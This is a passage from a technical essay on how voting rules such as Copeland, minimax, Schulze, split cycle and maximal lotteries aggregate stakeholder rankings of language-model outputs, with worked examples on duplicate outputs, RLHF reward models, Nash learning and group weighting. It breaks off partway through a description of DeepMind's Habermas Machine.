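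This condition does not cover all duplicates. In the 101-stakeholder profile, adding E to the outputs A, B, C and D removes A from the winners under Copeland's rule. E is not a spoiler in this sense, because it beats A by one vote.

Under ranked pairs and Schulze, adding a candidate that loses to the current winner can still change the winner. In Holliday and Pacuit's example for ranked pairs, the rule starts with four candidates and accepts a over b, b over c and c over d. This chain blocks d's majority over a, so a wins. A fifth candidate, e, loses to a, but the majorities for c over e and e over b are larger than b's majority over c and block it. Without b over c in the chain, the rule accepts d over a, and c wins. Adding a mediocre output to the sample could likewise change which of two better outputs wins.

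Split cycle is immune and also satisfies a stronger condition, *stability for winners*. This condition requires that if x would win without y and a majority prefers x to y, x must still win after y joins. Minimax violates it in the 15-stakeholder profile. Without d, outputs a, b and c tie, and each beats d, yet adding d makes d the only winner.

| Rule | Independent of clones | Immune to spoilers | Single winner if all margins differ |
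|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | no | yes | not always |
| Minimax | no | yes | yes |
| Ranked pairs | yes, with suitable tie-breaking | no | yes |
| Schulze | yes | no | yes |
| Split cycle | yes | yes | not always |

Split cycle's stability comes with more ties. Holliday and Pacuit's simulations estimate the average number of winners when there are very many voters. For split cycle it is 1.01 with four candidates, 1.16 with ten and 1.62 with thirty, compared with 1.26, 1.31 and 1.25 for Copeland's rule. Holliday and Pacuit also prove that, given one further weak condition, no rule that satisfies stability for winners can almost always pick a single winner in large elections. With ten outputs, the extra ties seem a minor drawback. A developer who breaks them by another method should still check that duplicates can't influence that method.

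Computing time matters mainly for ranked pairs. Schulze's algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of outputs, which is trivial for a list of twenty, and split cycle can use a similar algorithm. Ranked pairs is quick if the developer fixes the order in which equal majorities are considered. Finding every output that could win under some such order is much harder, and this limited the number of cases Holliday and Pacuit could simulate.

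Schulze describes his rule as a slight modification of minimax, and cites random simulations in which the two agreed almost 99 per cent of the time. Random profiles seldom contain three or more clones, so this figure doesn't show that minimax is safe to use on a list full of paraphrases. It does suggest that a developer who switches to Schulze's rule would keep most of minimax's behaviour. Schulze counts more than 200 organizations that use his rule, including the Debian software project.

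### When stakeholders do not always rank duplicates together

Exact clones become rare as panels grow, because two similar outputs stop being clones if even one person ranks something between them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close a pair comes to being clones by the share of people who do not rank the two side by side, and by the average number of options that people place between them. In the 21-stakeholder example about basic income, 18 people rank B and D, the survey with evidence and the one without, side by side. The other three put only C between them, so both measures equal 3/21. Adding D was enough to change the Borda winner from C to B.

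Ranked pairs, Schulze and split cycle lose their guarantee as soon as two outputs are no longer exact clones. With only A, B and D from the 101-stakeholder profile, A and B are next to each other in 99 rankings, and all three rules choose A. If B is removed, D wins by 51–50. A had won because B's majority over D was part of the chain that outweighed D's narrow majority over A.

In this case the developer could remove A instead, and B would beat D by 52–49, so one of the two similar outputs would still win. Delemazure shows that with four or more options, even this weaker protection can fail. In the example, scaled to 1,000 voters, 987 rank a and b side by side. Ranked pairs and Schulze choose a from the full list, c if b is removed, and d if a is removed.

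The example relies on near-ties. Apart from a's victory over b, no margin exceeds 12, and 13 people rank another output between a and b. Changing those 13 rankings to make a and b exact clones would change any margin by at most 26. If the Schulze winner's chains were stronger than its rivals' by several times that amount, removing one of the two outputs could not change which answer won. In practice, the protection therefore weakens gradually, and a developer can check how much remains.

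Delemazure's data are consistent with this. One dataset contains 2,581 cases in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to reflect the group's opinions. In 36.5 per cent of cases, all five people ranked the same two statements next to each other, compared with 17.3 per cent for random rankings. Part of the excess arises because participants often submitted nearly identical rankings, so the excess alone doesn't show that the paired statements were alike.

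Delemazure then looked at pairs of statements that four of the five people ranked side by side. A rule passed a strict test if the developer could remove either statement without changing the result, except by replacing one statement in the pair with the other. The ranked pairs rule passed for 83 per cent of these pairs, and the Borda rule for 71 per cent. In Scottish local elections, ranked pairs passed for 94 per cent of the pairs that at least 80 per cent of voters ranked side by side, and Borda for 84 per cent. Delemazure did not test Copeland's rule or minimax.

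### Duplicates in reward-model training

Developers who train a reward model need stable scores for all outputs, not just a stable winner. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) represent each output as a point in a feature space, such as a text embedding (a list of numbers that encodes a text's content). They call a training method *robust to approximate clones* if, for any list of outputs and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding an output within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ and gives the two neighbours rewards within δ of each other. The condition assumes enough data for the observed win rates to match those of the population.

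A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each output a score, fitted so that score differences predict which of two outputs people prefer. When every output has its own score, the model orders outputs by average win rate, as the Borda rule does. Procaccia and colleagues show with three types of annotator, making up 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the population, that even an exact copy can change this order:

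| | Win rate against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Output a has the highest total at first. When c is copied, each output's result against c counts twice. Because b does better against c than a does, b moves into first place.

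Their remedy gives each output x a weight w(x), equal to the share of a chosen reference space that lies closer to x than to any other output on the list. Training then minimizes

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)².

The first sum runs over pairs of outputs and the second over single outputs. Here p(x, y) is the share of its comparisons with y that x wins, r(x) is the reward for x, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and the constant λ > 0 keeps the rewards from growing without limit. If all weights are equal, this is the usual loss apart from its scale. Suppose a, b and c each start with a weight of one third. If c is copied, the two versions split its weight and get one sixth each. The weighted average win rates stay at 0.53 for a and 0.50 for b, and a remains first.

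Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris focused on romance, art or food. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, whose preferences formed a cycle. When the researchers added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were similar to those about food, art moved ahead of romance under the usual loss, but the average rewards hardly changed under the weighted loss. The researchers designed this case to bring out the problem and say it doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in real data.

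The guarantee depends on how similarity is measured, because it assumes that each annotator's reward differs little between outputs that are close in the feature space. Adding the word "not" or a sentence of religious context might barely move an output in that space but matter a great deal to some people. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method replaces the task of finding duplicates with the task of defining when two responses are close.

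The weights also depend on the reference space. In an illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, the space is a square with outputs at three of its corners. The two outputs at diagonally opposite corners get weights of 0.375 each, and the third gets 0.25, although none is a duplicate. The weights measure how isolated an output is, regardless of what stakeholders think of it, so an eccentric answer could count for more than a typical one. The method is still a weighted form of the Borda rule and may fail to select a Condorcet winner.

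### Merging duplicates before the vote

A simpler approach is to keep one version of each answer and ask people to rank only those. This reduces the work, since five outputs require ten pairwise comparisons and three require only three. Procaccia and colleagues suggest that grouping similar responses would also give more data on each group in reward-model training, where each response often appears in only one comparison.

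Merging works well for exact clones. Reducing a, b and c to one output gives a 9–6 win over d, whichever version the developer keeps. Merging also removes the cycle of paraphrases that distorts minimax's result. Copeland's rule would no longer reward an answer for having duplicates, although it would still tie A, B and D.

Approximate duplicates are harder to handle because the developer has to choose how similar two outputs must be to count as one answer, and a slight difference in similarity can change how a pair is counted. Outputs can also form chains in which x resembles y and y resembles z, but x and z have little in common. The developer could avoid these judgments by waiting for the rankings and merging only exact clones, but there may be none. Delemazure found no exact clones in any of 1,070 Scottish elections, even though parties often ran several candidates.

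Mistakenly merging outputs as near-duplicates can change which output wins. In the full 101-stakeholder profile, all but two people rank A, B and C together, so a developer might treat the three as one answer. If the developer keeps only A, D wins by 51–50. If the developer keeps only B, it beats D and E by 52–49, although 99 people prefer A to B. With all five outputs on the list, minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and split cycle all choose A.

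It is therefore safer to merge only outputs that differ in trivial wording and to use a clone-independent rule for the rest. Under such a rule, leaving exact clones on the list takes stakeholders more time but cannot change which answer wins. Merging outputs that stakeholders regard as different can change the result under any rule, because the rule cannot choose an option that was never on the list.

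## Choosing a lottery over outputs when majorities cycle

Copeland's rule, minimax and the clone-independent rules are designed to select one winning output, which requires a tie-breaker when the cycle is symmetrical. A language model samples its answers, so it doesn't have to give the same one every time. A developer can therefore divide the probability among the outputs in a cycle.

A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over outputs that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head comparison. If p(x) is the probability of drawing x and m(x, y) is the margin of x over y, then p is a maximal lottery when

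Σ p(x) m(x, y) ≥ 0 for every output y,

where the sum runs over x. Checking single outputs is enough, because the result against any other distribution is an average of the results against single outputs. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, credit this rule to Peter Fishburn in 1984. Germain Kreweras had proposed a version in 1965 that used only the winner of each comparison.

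### Why a maximal lottery always exists

In the game above, two players each name an output, and the first receives the margin of their output over the other's. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both players may randomize, the highest average margin v that the first can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second can hold them. Both players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss, so swapping their roles shows that v = −v, and v must be 0. Some distribution over outputs, called a maximal lottery, therefore guarantees an average margin of at least zero against any output.

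If there is a Condorcet winner c, the lottery always selects it. Every other output has a negative margin against c, so a distribution that gives any probability to another output loses to c on average.

A similar argument shows that the lottery never selects an output outside the Smith set. If the opponent plays a maximal lottery for the Smith set alone, outputs in the set at best break even against it on average, and outputs outside the set lose to it. A lottery that gives any probability to outputs outside the set therefore loses to it on average.

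Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the solution mixes outputs exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They also show that, without ties, such a mixture includes at least three outputs. Two are not enough, because one would beat the other and also beat any mixture of the two. With an odd number of stakeholders who rank every output, there is only one maximal lottery.

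### A third answer for the 101 stakeholders

When three outputs form a cycle, the lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 23-voter example, x beats y by a margin of 1, y beats z by 3 and z beats x by 7. The probabilities are 3/11 for x, 7/11 for y and 1/11 for z. The most likely output, y, is also the minimax choice.

In the 101-stakeholder profile, the lottery gives C no probability, because B beats C and does equally well against everything else. It excludes E for the same reason, since D beats E. The remaining three outputs form a cycle:

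| Output | Beats | Loses to | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B by 97 | D by 1 | 3 | 3/101 |
| B | D by 3 | A by 97 | 1 | 1/101 |
| D | A by 1 | B by 3 | 97 | 97/101 |

Copeland's rule chooses B and minimax chooses A, but the lottery selects D about 96 per cent of the time. In the game, only B beats D, and players seldom name B because it risks losing to A by 97 votes. D is therefore fairly safe, and it beats A by one vote. On average, 49 stakeholders prefer a random draw to A and 49 prefer A. These counts fall short of the total because the draw is sometimes A itself.

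This result depends on very small majorities. If one of the 49 stakeholders who rank D first moved A to the top, A would become the Condorcet winner and its probability would rise from 3 per cent to 100 per cent. Minimax would choose A in both cases. In the five-stakeholder version of the same profile, A beats B by only 1 and gets a probability of 3/5. Oddly, as the panel grows and A beats B by more, probability moves from A to D. Kreweras's version ignores the margins and gives A, B and D a third each.

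### From outputs to whole models

Google DeepMind researchers introduced *Nash learning from human feedback* in 2023. It applies the same idea to a *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer to each prompt. A neural network first learns to estimate how likely a person is to prefer one answer to another. The goal of training is then a policy whose answers people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time.

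In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that this policy is the maximal lottery for a given prompt. The result holds even if some people are indifferent between two answers, provided they pick one at random.

In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Halpern and colleagues give the resulting payoff for a policy p against a rival q as

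P(p beats q) − τ KL(p, ref) + τ KL(q, ref).

Here P(p beats q) is the probability that a random person prefers an answer drawn from p to one drawn from q, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a distribution has moved from the reference. The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. In it, each answer's probability is proportional to

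ref(x) × exp(R(x)/τ),

where R(x) is the probability that a person prefers x to a draw from the equilibrium itself.

The penalty can change which output is most likely. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and D a probability of one third each and never produces C or E. With τ = 0.1, the solution for the 101 stakeholders gives A about 51.5 per cent, D 44.5 per cent and B 4 per cent. A one-vote majority is too small to outweigh the penalty, so D's large lead disappears. If one stakeholder switches, giving A the one-vote majority over D, A's share rises only to about 54 per cent.

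The penalty weakens the guarantee. Because the penalized game is also symmetric, people prefer a draw from the equilibrium to a given output y with probability at least 1/2 − τ log(1/ref(y)). When τ = 0.1, this bound is 34 per cent for an output that the reference model produces a fifth of the time. For an output that the model almost never produces, the formula guarantees nothing, so the penalty can keep an output rare even if most people would prefer it.

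### Experiments with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared this approach with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They asked the model for its favourite colour among red, blue and green. For each of the 2,048 comparisons in a training set, they drew two colours and a simulated person at random.

The lottery came from the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. The model samples several answers, scores each by how often people would prefer it to the others, and learns from those scores. The standard method first fitted a reward model to the same data.

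| Simulated population | Standard RLHF | Lottery method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5: red, green, blue; 3 of 5: blue, red, green | almost always red | almost always blue |
| The same people without green | almost always blue | almost always blue |
| Three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle | always one colour, green in the reported run | each colour about 33% of the time |

Three of the five simulated people rank blue first, but the Borda rule gives red 7 points and blue 6. The first result therefore confirms that reward learning can follow the Borda rule where the lottery follows the majority.

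Maura-Rivero and colleagues present the comparison with and without green as evidence that the lottery method is independent of irrelevant alternatives. But blue is the Condorcet winner in both cases, so any Condorcet-consistent rule would have passed this test. When majorities cycle, the lottery can violate the ordinary form of independence. In the 101-stakeholder profile, A has no chance of selection when D is the only other option, but adding B raises A's chance to 3/101.

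The equal split in the third experiment is also weak evidence, because two of the training settings push towards an even split. One was a stronger reward for variety, and the other forced a tenth of each batch to consist of the three colours in equal shares. A cycle with unequal margins, such as the 23-voter example, would be a better test.

### Welfare when choices are noisy

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, drop the assumption that costs are distances. They assume instead that each person's utility for each output lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose between outputs with some randomness. The chance that person i prefers x to y is

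σ(η(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is a separate Bradley-Terry model for each person. The number η measures how reliably people choose the output with the higher utility. At η = 0 they choose at random, and their choices become more consistent as η grows. Distortion is again a worst-case ratio of average utilities, here assuming unlimited data.

The maximal lottery has a distortion of exactly

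F = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The proof compares the curve σ with straight lines:

1. Let L = 1/4, the slope of σ at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η, its average slope between 0 and η. Since σ flattens out, ℓ is smaller than L.
2. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(Lu − ℓv).
3. Let W be average utility, p the maximal lottery and b the best output. People prefer a draw from p to b at least half the time, so averaging step 2 over people and draws gives 0 ≤ L W(p) − ℓ W(b).
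4. Therefore W(b)/W(p) ≤ L/ℓ, which equals F.

No method can guarantee less if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose a small minority gets a utility of 1 from output a and 0 from the rest, while everyone else gets a tiny utility from every output except a. The group sizes can be chosen so that every comparison splits 50–50. No method can then identify a from the data, even though its average utility is F times that of the others.

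Without a penalty, standard reward learning selects the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most F² and, for large η, at least about η, which is twice the lottery's. Step 2 also implies that Copeland's rule has distortion at most F² if majorities come from these average choice probabilities, because Copeland's choice beats every rival in at most two steps and each step increases the distortion by a factor of at most F.

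| η | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lottery's distortion | Upper limit for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Unlike the limits for minimax, these don't depend on the number of outputs. They are possible because the weaker a person's preference is, the closer their answers are to random, so their errors can be used to infer how much they care. For people who always rank in the same order, η is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The model assumes that η is the same for everyone, so it treats a tired rater with strong views like an alert one with weak views.

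The difference between the methods grows when training must keep the model close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three outputs, in which most people like c best, get a little utility from a and get none from b, while a tiny minority cares only about b. Nearly all the comparisons pair a or b with c, and because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference model almost never produces c, training can effectively choose only between a and b, and it selects b, which gives people far less utility on average.

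In examples of this kind, the distortion of standard RLHF grows exponentially with η. Nash learning keeps the limit F relative to every policy that stays at least as close to the reference. This is because the opposing policy in the game must also stay close, which makes the direct comparison of a with b decisive.

### What lotteries keep that single-winner rules lose

*Population-consistency* is a slightly weaker form of reinforcement, which requires that if two separate panels select the same lottery, the combined panel can select it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because margins add up, so a lottery that is never behind in either panel is not behind in the combined panel. Deterministic Condorcet-consistent rules cannot meet this kind of requirement, so they are subject to the merging paradox.

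The lottery rule also satisfies *composition-consistency*, which requires that a group of exact clones get the same total probability as a single version would, and that its members share this total as they would if they were the only outputs. Adding C and E to A, B and D changed Copeland's choice but leaves the lottery unchanged. B keeps its whole 1/101 because everyone prefers B to C.

Brandl and Brandt prove that no deterministic rule can satisfy both population-consistency and independence of clones under a few mild conditions, such as that duplicating every voter leaves the result unchanged. Ranked pairs and split cycle are independent of clones but not population-consistent, and the reverse is true of the Borda rule. The maximal lottery is the only probabilistic rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency.

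An earlier proof from 2016 described a population by the share of people with each ranking. The new proof covers panels with a finite number of voters. It requires an unlimited supply of possible options, because other rules can also qualify when there is a fixed set of four or more. This assumption is reasonable for text outputs.

Maximal lotteries also avoid a version of the no-show paradox. Let p be the maximal lottery without stakeholder i's ranking and q the one with it. Before i's ranking is added, q does not beat p, and afterwards p does not beat q. Adding the ranking therefore cannot have shifted the margin between them towards p. So if we draw one output from each lottery, i is at least as likely to prefer the one from q as the one from p. This comparison ignores how strongly i prefers one output to another, so a stakeholder who cares mainly about one output could still regret taking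 part.

### Objections to answering at random

Under a lottery, two users who ask the same question can get different answers purely by chance. This matters little for a poem, and Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from several policies can help creative work by keeping answers varied. But users who ask about religion or public policy may compare answers and expect consistency. A developer could draw one output and give it to everyone, but a majority might then permanently prefer a particular alternative to it.

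Another reply is to let answers depend on which groups a user belongs to. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that can use a different lottery for each combination of groups. With enough data, no single lottery is much preferred to the policy on average within any group, even if the groups overlap. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from one output and 0 from another, and the other half get the reverse. Any fixed lottery over the two outputs then gives an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that knows each user's group can give 1.

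Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Coffee is an easy case because people don't mind if others drink a different one. On contested questions, tailoring answers to groups could reinforce what each group already believes.

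A lottery can also select an output even though almost all stakeholders prefer one particular alternative to it. If a million users ask the question in the 101-stakeholder example, about 9,900 will get B, although 99 of the 101 stakeholders prefer A. The developer can avoid this by removing B and using A with a probability of 3 per cent and D with 97 per cent. This lottery ties on average with B and C, beats A and E, and loses to D by an average of only 0.03 votes.

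A maximal lottery doesn't guarantee minorities a share of the answers. If 51 per cent of stakeholders rank x first and 49 per cent rank y first, it always selects x. Mixing preserves minority preferences only when majorities cycle, and not in proportion to support, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to preserve them. A developer who wants proportional shares could draw a stakeholder at random and use their first choice. This would select A 50 times in 101, D 49 times and B twice, but it isn't Condorcet-consistent.

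Halpern and colleagues report that approximate duplicates can still change a maximal lottery, however close the approximation is. Suppose the 101 stakeholders also rank A*, a paraphrase of A. All but one of them place it immediately above A, and the exception, one of the 49 who rank D first, puts it at the top. A* then beats D and E by 51–50 and all the others easily, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the probability of getting A or its paraphrase rises from 3 per cent to 100 per cent. The same happens in larger versions of the profile, where the one unusual ranking is an ever smaller share of the total. A penalty makes the equilibrium less sensitive to such narrow majorities, but the result then depends more on how often the reference model produces each version.

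### When models learn from one another

A maximal lottery can also emerge from training without anyone choosing it as the target. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, analyses a network of agents that each train a model on their own preference data while observing some of the others' models. Institutions that cannot pool their data might train models this way. In every round, each agent shifts its model towards outputs that do well against competing answers, with a penalty for moving away from a reference. The competing answers and the reference can each be fixed or come from the models the agent observes.

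If both come from the other models, an agent's weight in the result is its share of the network's long-run attention divided by the strength of its penalty. Combining the agents' head-to-head tables with these weights gives one table for the whole network. If this table has a Condorcet winner, the models settle on that output provided they start close enough to it. If it has none and no comparison is tied, a small disturbance pushes the models away from any state in which they all give the same output. Vojnović leaves open where they go next.

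If we combine the agents' models in each round and average the results over time, we get approximately a maximal lottery for the weighted table. The error falls with longer training and smaller steps, but some can remain if the agents' preferences differ. A model saved at any one moment can be far from the average, so this result doesn't apply to it.

The source of the competing answers can decide the outcome. In one of Vojnović's examples, a central agent with a quarter of the influence prefers one output by 6 points, and two others with three eighths each prefer another by 1 point. If the competing answers are fixed, the size of each preference counts, and the central agent's output wins by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If they come from the models themselves, only the chance of winning a comparison counts. For the central agent that chance is at most 1, which is 0.5 above even, so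 it contributes no more than 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. For the other two it is 73 per cent, which is 0.23 above even, so together they contribute 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17, and their output wins.

The limit on how much a strong preference can count does not limit an agent's influence on the network. Suppose every other agent observes one central model, and each gives it twice as much attention as the central model gives all of them combined. The central model then has two thirds of the influence, however many followers it has. If all the penalties are equal, it decides every comparison in which its preference is certain, even if all the followers disagree.

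## Weighting and combining stakeholder groups

Most of the profiles so far gave each member of a panel one vote. Before applying any rule, a developer has to decide whose rankings to collect and how much each should count. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system will affect, and note that others may have to speak for small children and animals. No developer can ask all of these people to rank outputs, but a developer could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their vote to someone they trust. Researchers have mostly recruited raters through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk.

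### Three ways to set the weights

Copeland's rule and minimax need only the head-to-head counts, so weights are easy to add. Let w(g) be the weight of group g, with all weights adding up to 1, and let s(g, x, y) be the share of the group that ranks x above y. The weighted count is then

N(x, y) = Σ w(g) s(g, x, y).

There are three common ways to choose the weights:

- *One person, one vote* gives a group its share of the population. If the panel has too few members of a group, each of them has to count for more than one.
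- *Equal weight per group* ignores how many people a group contains.
- *Influence weights* are whatever the developer thinks right, such as a larger weight for people who have more at stake.

The 101 stakeholders from the earlier profile form three groups, each with a single ranking. The last two rows of the table use invented influence weights:

| Weighting | 50 people, A first | 49 people, D first | 2 people, B first | Copeland | Minimax | Borda |
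|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 49.5% | 48.5% | 2% | B | A | A |
| Equal per group | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | B | A, B and D tie | B |
| Influence weights | 25% | 45% | 30% | B | D | D |
| Influence weights | 60% | 25% | 15% | A | A | A |

If the groups have equal weight, each of the two people who rank B first has 25 times the influence of someone in the largest group. The largest opposition to B falls from 98 per cent to two thirds, the same as for A and D, so the three now tie under minimax.

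Copeland's rule chooses B in the first three rows because no majority changes direction until one group has more than half of the weight. Minimax is more sensitive to the weights. As long as no group has half of the weight, the largest opposition to A, B or D is the combined weight of the two groups that don't rank it first, so minimax chooses the heaviest group's favourite. If a group has more than half of the weight, its favourite is the Condorcet winner however the remaining weight is divided.

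The result under equal weighting also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose the developer divides the 50 people by region into three groups. Three of the five groups now rank A first, so A is the Condorcet winner, although no one's ranking has changed. Equal weights are easier to defend for bodies that exist independently of the survey, such as countries or professional associations, than for categories the developer created.

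People also belong to several groups at once. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that a weighted sum of this kind works only if the groups don't overlap and together cover everyone. They also warn that a correct total can hide large errors. In their example, two equal-sized groups choose an option with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the overall 50 per cent, but is off by 60 points for each group. Finer groups would expose more of these errors, but each estimate would be based on fewer people.

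### Letting each group decide first

A developer could instead ask each group to make its own choice and then count the groups. This can reverse the result even when all groups are the same size:

| Group | Prefer x | Prefer y | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | x |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | x |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | y |
| All | 6 | 9 | x, by two groups to one |

Output x wins among the groups, but nine of the 15 people prefer y. This happens because the first stage treats a 3–2 majority the same as a 5–0 majority, much as Copeland's rule does with outputs. The weights don't cause the reversal, since each group has a third of the people and a third of the votes. With many large groups, an output can win with the support of just over a quarter of the people, if its supporters are a bare majority in a bare majority of the groups.

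Voting in two stages can be justified, for example if national regulators must each answer for their own decision. But a developer who only wants groups to count equally can weight the head-to-head counts instead. In the example, y then wins by 60 to 40 per cent.

With more than two outputs, a group also has to report more than its favourite. If each of the three groups in the 101-stakeholder profile named only its favourite, A, B and D would tie. Full rankings would be more informative, but a group's own majorities may form a cycle, leaving it no majority ranking to report.

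### When two panels agree and the combined panel does not

Suppose a developer runs panels in two countries and later pools the rankings. Because every Condorcet-consistent rule violates reinforcement, both panels can choose the same output while the pooled panel chooses another. Young and Levenglick's proof of this merging paradox leads to an example with 13 voters. Brandt and colleagues present a simpler one with nine, which they credit to Keyvan Kardel:

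| Panel | Stakeholders | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | a, b, c |
| First | 2 | b, c, a |
| First | 2 | c, a, b |
| Second | 2 | a, c, b |
| Second | 1 | c, a, b |

The first panel is a symmetrical cycle, so the rule needs a tie-breaker. Suppose it selects a. In the second panel, a is the Condorcet winner. But when the panels are pooled, c beats both a and b by 5–4, so every Condorcet-consistent rule must choose c. If the tie-breaker selected b or c from the first panel instead, relabeling the outputs in the second panel would produce the same conflict.

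The paradox doesn't depend on ties. Three copies of the 23-voter profile form a panel of 69 in which x beats y by 3 votes, y beats z by 9 and z beats x by 21, so minimax chooses y. In a second panel of 23 people, 12 rank y, x, z and 11 rank x, y, z, so y is the Condorcet winner and minimax chooses it again. When the two panels are pooled, x beats both y and z by two votes, so x is the Condorcet winner and minimax chooses x.

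The minimum of eight voters mentioned earlier comes from a computer search. Brandt and colleagues constructed a version of minimax, with an elaborate tie-breaker, that avoids the paradox with up to seven voters. If a rule treats all voters and all outputs alike, five voters are enough for the paradox to occur.

The Borda rule avoids the merging paradox because the points from two panels add up. Young proved in 1975 that, under mild conditions, the only rules that always avoid it are *scoring rules*, which award fixed points for each place in a ranking. No scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent. For example, two people might rank three outputs a, b, c, while three others rank them b, a, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Output a beats both others by 3–2, but a and b each have two first places, two second places and one third, so any scoring rule must give them the same total. Maximal lotteries also avoid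 the merging paradox, but only by choosing at random.

The paradox is less serious than it looks, because both panels choose a but disagree about whether a is better than c. In the nine-person example, the first panel prefers c to a by 4–2 and the second prefers a to c by 2–1, so five of the nine people prefer c to a. If two countries each chose a, a developer could still find it awkward to tell them that together they chose c. It would be sensible to decide before collecting any rankings whether to pool them.

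### When taking part makes the result worse

A stakeholder can also get an output they prefer by not voting, which is called the no-show paradox. Moulin's proof for four or more outputs used 25 voters, but Brandt and colleagues report that 12 are enough and that no proof can use fewer.

Minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order escapes the paradox when there are three outputs. To see why, suppose a newcomer joins and consider where they rank the current choice:

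- If they rank it first, all its margins rise by one. No other output's worst margin can rise by more, so it remains the choice.
- If they rank it second, only their last choice would be worse for them. All the margins of that output fall by one, and the current choice's worst margin can't fall by more, so their last choice can't overtake it.
- If they rank it last, the result can't get any worse for them.

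This argument breaks down with four outputs because the newcomer's third choice can overtake their second. Suppose r beats p by 6, q beats s by 6 and s beats r by 4, while p beats q, r beats q and p beats s by 2 each. By the theorem of Debord mentioned earlier, some set of rankings produces these margins. Two people who rank the outputs p, q, r, s then join:

| Output | Worst loss before | Worst loss after |
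|---|---|---|
| p | 6, to r | 4, to r |
| q | 2, to p and r | 4, to p |
| r | 4, to s | 2, to s |
| s | 6, to q | 8, to q |

Minimax chooses q without the newcomers and r with them, although both prefer q to r.

Few raters could predict the paradox well enough to abstain on purpose. It matters more when the developer chooses weights, because increasing a group's weight has the same effect as adding people with its rankings. A developer who recruits more members of an under-represented group, or counts them double, may get an output that the group likes less. Minimax offers some protection with any number of outputs, because giving more weight to people who rank the chosen output first can never displace it. Where this protection doesn't apply, the developer can test the result at several plausible weights.

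### The largest opposition is not the worst-off group

Minimax keeps the largest opposition small, which may sound like protecting the people who fare worst. But the largest opposition measures how many people would rather have one particular alternative, and not how badly any of them does. The difference is clearest when two groups hold opposite views. Suppose 51 per cent of stakeholders rank five outputs from a to e and 49 per cent rank them from e to a:

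| Output | Place for the 51% | Place for the 49% | Largest opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1st | 5th | 49% |
| b | 2nd | 4th | 51% |
| c | 3rd | 3rd | 51% |
| d | 4th | 2nd | 51% |
| e | 5th | 1st | 51% |

Output a is the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet-consistent rule chooses it, even though the smaller group ranks it last. The Borda rule also chooses a. With 100 people, a gets 204 points, b gets 202 and c gets 200. An *egalitarian* rule, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, would choose c if we measure welfare by place in the ranking. The largest opposition to c is only two percentage points higher than the largest opposition to a.

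### The Habermas Machine

The *Habermas Machine*, a system from Google DeepMind, puts a Condorcet-consistent rule to work on exactly this kind of disagreement. It writes statements that people with different views on a political question might all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, and it takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A round takes about 15 minutes:

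1. Around five participants privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The Schulze rule, which compares chains of majorities, selects one. The system repeats this step until it has four statements.
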